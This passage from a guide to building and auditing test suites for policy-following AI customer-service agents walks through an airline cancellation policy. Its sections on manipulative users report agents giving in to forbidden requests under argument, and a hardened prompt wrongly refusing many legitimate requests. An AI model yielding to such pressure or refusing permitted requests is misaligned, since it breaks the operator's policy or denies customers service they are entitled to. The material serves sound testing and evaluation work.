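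A real model might include those two cases unprompted, so the example can't be used to estimate how often models omit them. It shows how to combine the methods with little effort. The model supplies natural requests and situations that the tester might not have thought of, and the rule model identifies the rows that are still missing.

### The methods side by side

The figures below come from different studies with different definitions of coverage and validity, so they can't be ranked by comparing percentages across rows.

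| Method | Coverage | Validity | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open request to a model | No guarantee; 38.1% of industry tests for long rulebooks, about 94% for short use cases with one strong model | The model usually sets the expected results, so each needs checking | $12.34 on average for rulebooks, plus 2–4 hours of review | Several studies, with very different results |
| Requirements and personas | Every listed requirement, but not every situation | Depends on later filtering, which can remove hard cases | A few dollars for a small suite | Yadav's suite detected one of seven defects |
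| IntellAgent | Extracted rules, in combinations that a model considers likely | No measured rate; visible faults in the published example | Fully automatic | Scores correlate with τ-bench for six older models |
| AgentEval | 64–82 documented boundaries per domain, mostly on one side | 47.7–68.1% of expected results follow from the agent's documents | Under two hours per domain | 7 of 16 planted faults |
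| AdaT² | 71–147 documented boundaries per domain, mostly on one side | 62.7–83.3% of expected results follow from the agent's documents | Up to 550 attempts to write a test per domain, plus running and judging | 12 of 16 planted faults, with over three times as many tests as AgentEval |
| POLARIS | Every extracted prohibition, with violations only | 92.9% of requests on target | About $2.50 per thousand requests | Six small, older models |
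| RAFT | 93.2% of industry tests | 90.6% of tests match an industry test | $2.84 on average, plus about an hour of review | Six financial rulebooks, and five sets of traffic and power-grid rules |
| MC/DC from a rule model | Both sides of every condition | Expected results follow from the reviewed rules; messages and records still need checking | Time to build and review the rule model; at least *n* + 1 tests for *n* conditions in the strict form | Good results for avionics and access control, but no direct trial against model-written sets |
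| Pairwise array from a rule model | Every pair of values, even where another condition hides its effect | Same as for MC/DC | Same preparation; six tests for five conditions | Mixed results for language models, mostly on the wording and circumstances of requests |

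## Blind spots of each method and how to look for them

A suite can only fail an agent for breaking an expectation that somebody wrote down, so some failures stay out of reach however many cases it contains. Seven kinds matter most for a policy suite:

| Blind spot | Methods that miss it | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| A rule missing from the policy | Every method that starts from the text | Real requests fit no row of the rule model |
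| One misreading in both the tests and the expected results | Sets in which one model family has several roles, and any unreviewed rule model | High scores, but the policy's owner rejects some expected results |
| Conflicts between rules far apart in the text | One test per clause, and MC/DC on each rule separately | Good models disagree about the same case |
| Order and memory | Decision tables, MC/DC and pairwise arrays of conditions | The agent passes single-message cases and fails long conversations |
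| Vague terms | Every method that needs true-or-false conditions | Judges disagree about the same reply |
| Users who argue or mislead | Rule tests in plain messages, and cooperative simulated users | The agent refuses at first, then gives in |
| Harm that breaks no rule | Every method that takes its expected results from the policy | Customers complain about outcomes that the suite counts as correct |

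### Rules missing from the policy

The cancellation policy has no rule about who may request a cancellation. Suppose a man has his former partner's booking code and asks the agent to cancel her business-class trip. The situation is 00100, so the expected result is to cancel. Even a suite of all 32 situations can't reveal the problem, because identity isn't one of the five conditions. A language model might generate this case, but it would have to supply the expected result from general knowledge, as AgentEval often did.

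Real requests are the best place to look for such gaps. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared 1,851 questions that a Google tool generated from a university faculty's documents with 322 questions from its students. Every generated question had a source in the documents, but 49% of the students' questions had none, because they needed live data or personal details, or were too vague to match to one document. The academic calendar accounted for 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones. Generating more questions would hardly have helped, since a random sample of 165 generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set.

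An airline's tester can try to assign each of a few hundred past messages to a row of the rule model. Messages that fit no row go to the policy's owner, who may know a rule that nobody wrote down. Until the owner decides, the expected result can be for the agent to pass the request to a colleague. A newer benchmark from Sierra deliberately includes a few rules that a simulated client knows but that appear in none of the company's records.

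Agents seem to handle gaps in a policy badly. In *Context2Agent Bench*, Devanathan, E and colleagues (2026) deleted decisive clauses from two customer-support rules, so that the right response was to leave the affected fields alone or ask a human. They report that undocumented gaps caused severe failures in every model they tested.

A rule can also be clear about what it requires but not about where it applies. Microsoft's *One requirement, many failure paths* describes ASSERT, an open-source tool that turns a requirement into test conversations. In its example, a banking agent needs verified authorization before it reads or changes the data of any customer or account with a sensitive risk level. The requirement did not name any products. The demonstration agent's developers had built a correct check for deposit accounts but never connected it to the loan, brokerage and client-record services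 they added later. ASSERT found the missing checks because it varied the product as well as the type of request and the pressure from the user.

That requirement has two conditions, sensitive and authorized. Three MC/DC tests would cover them, but the agent would pass all three if the tester only used deposit accounts. The remedy is to list every product, tool and database the agent can reach and add them as a circumstance. In Microsoft's comparison on 72 prompts, the violation rate was 8% for the original agent, 6% with a stricter prompt and zero with a single coded rule for all products. The comparison used one demonstration agent and synthetic cases, so it illustrates the method but doesn't show how common the problem is.

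### One misreading in both the tests and the answers

When the same model writes the test cases, plays the traveller, answers as the agent and judges the reply, the tests can miss its misreadings of the policy. If it misreads "unless" and concludes that a business-class traveller can cancel her return leg, the expected result, the agent's decision and the verdict will all contain the same mistake, and the test report will show no error.

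Yadav's airline experiment used nearly this design, because the model that wrote the scenarios belonged to the same family as the one that played the other three roles. The agent passed 88% of the generated scenarios and 50% of the hand-written ones. This gap is only weak evidence of shared misreadings, because easier generated scenarios or mistakes in the hand-written answer key would also produce it.

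#### Does a different model family help?

The usual precaution is to give one of the roles to another company's model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined how often models make the same mistake on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking at random among the wrong answers would produce a match 33% of the time. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, but so did more accurate models, even when from different companies.

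The cancellation policy has only two outcomes, so two models that are both wrong always agree. What matters is how often both are wrong at once. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a formula for this, where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors:

**both wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))**

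They had 15 open-weight models judge true and false claims, reading each verdict from the model's internal activity. The average correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. Suppose a model that writes expected results is wrong 10% of the time, and a second model checks its work:

| Checker | Its error rate | Correlation | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
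| Same family | 10% | 0.36 | 4.2% |
| Different family | 10% | 0.26 | 3.3% |
| Same family, more accurate | 5% | 0.36 | 2.9% |
| Fully independent | 10% | 0 | 1.0% |

Changing the model family removes about a fifth of the shared errors, and halving the checker's error rate removes about a third. The measured benefit of changing the family was even smaller. In the experiment, two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for models from different families. With another way of reading the models' internal activity, pairs from different families did slightly worse than pairs from the same family.

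Larger panels don't solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the panel equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, and when they were unanimous they were right 90.9% of the time. The majority vote scored 72.0%, and the best single judge 71.8%. People disagreed at least moderately on two thirds of the items, so the panel would probably do better on clear questions. But testers most want a second opinion on a policy's ambiguous sentences.

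Gorbett and colleagues also propose a check that needs no answer key. For the airline, the tester would ask a model "Must the agent cancel this booking?" and, in a separate conversation, "Must the agent refuse this request?" Exactly one answer should be yes. If two models both answer yes to both questions, the tester can tell that they share an error without knowing which answer is right. But the check misses consistent misreadings. For example, a model that misapplies "unless" will answer yes to cancelling and no to refusing every time.

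For that kind of error, there is no good substitute for a person who knows what the airline meant. If the tester can get human help with only one step, that step should be reviewing the rule model.

#### Narrow variety in generated cases

Models may also keep writing the same kinds of tests. The coding benchmark LiveCodeBench uses models to generate its tests. In *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took model-written programs that had passed these tests and submitted them to the programming site LeetCode, which found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones. Model-generated tests were especially poor at catching bugs in human-written code. Human errors were much more varied than the models' errors, which clustered together.

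Adding more tests of the same kind has a limit. If each test has a probability p of exposing a fault and the tests' successes have a correlation of ρ, Ma and colleagues estimate that the chance of detecting the fault can't rise above

**1 − (1 − p)^(1/ρ)**

With p = 10% and ρ = 0.1, the ceiling is 65%, even for thousands of tests. Ten independent tests would do as well.

The evidence is more mixed for open-ended writing. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda et al., 2026) re-examined a well-known claim that models' metaphors for time fall into just two clusters. It found many more, and time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. Still, 80.5% of 750 metaphors from 15 models compared time to a river. Changing the prompt reliably increased the variety, so a tester who wants unusual reasons for cancelling should ask for them explicitly. Targeting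 combinations of attributes also helps. *CoverSynth* (2026) did this and produced more varied question sets than the reference benchmarks for all five of its document collections.

Varied cases can still be unrealistic. In Kucia and Gawlik's study, the search systems put the right page in their top five results for 82–90% of the generated questions, but for only 53–55% of the students' questions that had a source page. *The Coverage Illusion* (2026) reports an error in the opposite direction. Judging by generated queries, over 90% of searches in a live system needed help from a language model, but only 27.8% of real ones did. Since the bias can go either way, a tester can't correct for it by lowering every score a little.

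### Conflicts between rules far apart in the text

Suppose another chapter of the airline's policy lets economy travellers pay for an upgrade at any time. A traveller with no grounds for cancelling could upgrade to business class and then cancel. Both steps follow the rules, but the airline probably didn't intend the result. Testing each clause won't reveal this loophole, and neither will testing all 32 situations, because the ticket class stays fixed within each one.

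Cao found nearly the same gap in the airline policy of τ²-bench. Passengers can't change basic economy flights, but they can change the cabin on any reservation, and the policy leaves open whether they may upgrade first and then change the flight. A later version of the benchmark allows the workaround in one task and forbids it in another, without changing the clause that caused the problem.

Cao audits each clause by asking whether it covers the scenario, settles the edge cases, can be combined with other clauses without ambiguity, and depends on anything unstated. Cao found 17 gaps in two policies this way before looking at any agent's results. Five of the gaps also explained failures in actual runs, affecting seven of the 50 airline tasks. In the retail domain, the agent's tools blocked the disputed actions, so the gaps there did no damage. A tester can therefore save time by first checking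 whether the tools allow a suspicious sequence of actions.

#### Disagreement as a signal

Reading every combination of clauses isn't practical for a long document. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, let disagreement between models point to the passages worth reading:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation" and "national sovereignty". Models wrote requests that put the two values in conflict, then rewrote them to favour one side. This gave more than 410,000 scenarios.
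2. Twelve models answered each request. Another model rated every answer from 0 to 6 for how strongly it favoured each value, and the spread of the ratings measured the disagreement.
3. For samples of these scenarios, three judge models compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's model specification, a public document on how its models should behave.

The judges flagged all five answers in 9.7% of high-disagreement scenarios and 0.7% of low-disagreement ones. If five models that share a specification answer differently and every answer seems to violate it, the specification may be contradictory. One recurring conflict was between assuming good intentions and refusing potentially dangerous requests.

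Disagreement among models is more useful for choosing which scenarios to read than for identifying what is wrong, since at least one answer passed in about nine out of ten high-disagreement scenarios. Agreement also doesn't prove that a passage is clear. In one scenario, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues say the refusals violate the specification's principle of presenting any point of view, but other readers might give more weight to its demand for accuracy.

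The same idea works on a smaller scale with pairs of rules instead of values. A policy with forty rules has 780 pairs. A model can write one request for each pair, and several models can then answer each request, given the policy. The tester reads the requests where their answers disagree.

### Vague terms

A suite with only clear cases of "bad weather" won't show that the term is vague. Having more than one judge read the same reply makes the problem visible. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of 5,000 replies. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the replies as problematic, while the other two judges flagged about 36% each. With only one judge, the study would have missed this disagreement, and its failure rate would have depended on which judge it used.

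The researchers attribute most of these splits to different interpretations of the specification, so a majority vote would remove useful information. The tester should give borderline cases to at least two judges from different families, report the split cases separately, and send the wording to the policy's owner.

### Order and memory in a long conversation

Each row of a decision table describes a single moment, so tests based on rows miss faults that depend on what happened earlier. Neither suite in Yadav's experiment detected the agent that kept only the last four turns of the conversation.

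Simulated customers can make such faults harder to find. In an example from *UserProxyBench* (2026), the customer volunteers her phone number before the agent asks, so the test no longer checks whether the agent would have asked. Real customers also correct themselves, and Devanathan and colleagues found that these corrections, too, caused severe failures in every model.

A few longer cases can cover most of this for the cancellation policy:

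- An insured traveller mentions that she no longer wants to go, asks several questions about baggage, and then requests a cancellation. The agent should still refuse.
- A traveller says she is ill, then explains that she meant her last trip and has simply changed her mind. The situation has moved from 00011 to 00010, so the agent should refuse.
- A business-class traveller asks whether she could cancel but doesn't ask the agent to do it. The booking should still be active at the end.

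The position of the deciding fact in the conversation can also replace one of the four circumstances in the nine-row table without changing the number of tests.

Devanathan and colleagues catch agents that guess by using pairs of tickets with the same opening message but different details and outcomes. An agent that doesn't ask for the details will fail at least one of the two. Each pair is an MC/DC pair in conversational form, and it works only if the simulated traveller withholds the details until asked.

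Some ordering faults don't show in the final result. An agent that reads a bank record and then checks the customer's authorization may give the same reply as one that checks first, so Microsoft has its judge read the full log of tool calls. Similarly, *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, has its judge check that when the policy requires confirmation, the agent gets it after looking up the record and before making an irreversible change. It also instructs the judge not to invent disclosure duties that the policy doesn't impose, which is a sensible instruction for any such prompt.

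### Users who argue or mislead

*Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at IBM that plays a customer who knows the policy and tries to get around it. On 20 airline requests that the policy forbids, an agent based on GPT-4o gave in to this customer in 70% of attempts and to the ordinary simulated customer from τ-bench in 42.5%. On 30 retail requests, where the agent had to authenticate the customer before acting, the rates were 2.5% and zero. The models are old, but the airline result suggests that a cooperative customer is a poor test of whether an agent will follow its policy.

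Ordinary people also behave differently from simulated customers. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people carried out 165 τ-bench tasks with the same agent that served 31 simulated customers. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. About 29% of people's messages were short, compared with 1% for customers played by GPT-4o, and 15% were polite, compared with 49%.

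Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) report in *Lost in Simulation* that changing only the model that plays the customer can move an agent's success rate by up to nine points. They also found that simulated customers made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulation for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, which seems right for an airline too.

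Cases where the customer argues are most useful when an argument could plausibly work. In a pilot for *PersonaChatBench* (2026), the customer's behaviour changed the outcome only when the policy offered a route to a different one. In the cancellation policy, the weak point is the covered reason, because the agent usually has only the traveller's word for it. Suppose an insured traveller says she has changed her mind, hears that this isn't a valid reason, and then says she has the flu. The policy doesn't specify whether the agent should believe her or ask for a doctor's note, so this is another question for the policy's owner.

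Each manipulative traveller should have a counterpart who is just as pushy but is entitled to cancel. Microsoft's banking example compares two fixes on 120 cases involving coercion. A hardened prompt eliminated the violations but mishandled 47% of legitimate requests, up from 27%. A separate classifier also eliminated the violations and left that rate at 27%. The two fixes would have scored the same on a suite with only manipulative customers.

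### Harm that breaks no rule

An insured traveller writes that her father died suddenly in an accident and that she can't fly on Saturday. Her reason is neither illness nor bad weather, so the policy requires the agent to refuse. Every method in the earlier comparison that follows the policy would count this refusal as a pass.

Choi and colleagues list a nearly identical case among policy gaps. If customers buy insurance for flexibility but the policy accepts only a few reasons, an agent can follow the clause and still fail to meet their legitimate expectations.

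Complaints about passed cases are the clearest sign of a blind spot. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the people playing customers judged 33% of the conversations that τ-bench scored as successes to be failures or only partial successes. They also judged 71% of the conversations it scored as failures to be successful. Customers' opinions help select which conversations a person should read, but they can't replace the policy, since a customer who receives an improper refund will probably be satisfied.

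The reader can ask whether the airline would defend the outcome in public. If not, the case goes to the policy's owner as a reason to change the policy, and the expected result stays the same until the policy changes.

### Judging someone else's suite

An airline that buys an agent will often receive a score from a suite it has never seen. An auditor can learn most of what matters from five requests:

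1. Ask for the rule model and compare it with the policy, sentence by sentence. Find out who approved the readings of ambiguous passages. If the developer has no rule model, build one for the most complicated rule and have a second reader assign the existing cases to its rows.
2. Ask for the list of rules, conditions and products that the suite doesn't cover. An empty list usually means that nobody looked. Even a good list won't predict every fault, as the agent that transferred every customer showed.
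3. Check a random sample by hand, along with every case that the agent failed. The auditing prompt in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) looks for two errors in an expected result: steps that the policy doesn't support, and required steps that are missing. Thirty random cases without an error still leave room for an error rate of almost 10%, at the usual 95% confidence level.
4. Ask which mutants survived, listed by type of fault. Also ask whether the developer tested the grading program. Devanathan and colleagues altered every expected field and action in their benchmark and confirmed that the grader rejected each altered version.
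5. Ask which cases come from real incidents. Then take five complaints that the developer hasn't seen and check whether the suite contains anything equivalent.

The auditor should also find out which models wrote the test cases, played the customer, answered the customer and judged the answers. If all of these models come from one family, the hand-checked sample needs to be larger, and someone outside the project should set its expected results before seeing the existing ones.

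When there's time for only one check, a good one is to look for a request that meets all but one of the longest rule's conditions. In the airline example, that is a request from an insured traveller who has changed her mind.

### Dividing 100 test cases

For the cancellation policy, a budget of 100 cases could be divided like this:

| Type of case | Number | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
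| Rule tests | 33 | All 32 situations, and one booking that is exactly 24 hours old |
| Circumstances | 24 | Three rule tests, each in eight more sets of circumstances |
| Free model-written cases | 23 | Judgement |
| Real incidents | 20 | Judgement |

The policy determines the 33 rule tests once the tester decides to run every situation. She can test the other two boundary values, a minute on either side of 24 hours, in situations already in the suite.

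The tester chooses the number of circumstance tests partly by judgement. She writes all the rule tests as polite, plain messages with one request and the deciding fact stated, as in the first row of the nine-row table. She then runs 00011, 00010 and 10011 in the other eight rows. These three tests isolate the covered reason and the exception for flown trips, which are probably the rules travellers dispute most. Running all seven tests from the mutation-tested suite this way would take 56 cases and leave only 11 for everything else.

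That leaves 43 cases, and no published study appears to show how best to divide them. One argument for using 20 incidents is that a random sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including a type of failure that accounts for 10% of an airline's incidents, while a sample of 10 has only a 65% chance. The 23 free cases should cover long conversations, persistent travellers and requests that the policy doesn't cover. The tester should ask for far more than 23 and discard those that repeat a situation and circumstances already in the suite.

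A new agent has no incidents of its own, but the airline's human staff have probably handled similar ones, and the tester can use their records instead. For a longer policy, the rule tests can no longer include every situation. A rule with 12 true-or-false conditions has 4,096 possible combinations, while strict MC/DC needs at least 13 tests. The tester might therefore use about 20 cases for that rule and its boundaries, and the remaining cases for conflicts with other rules.
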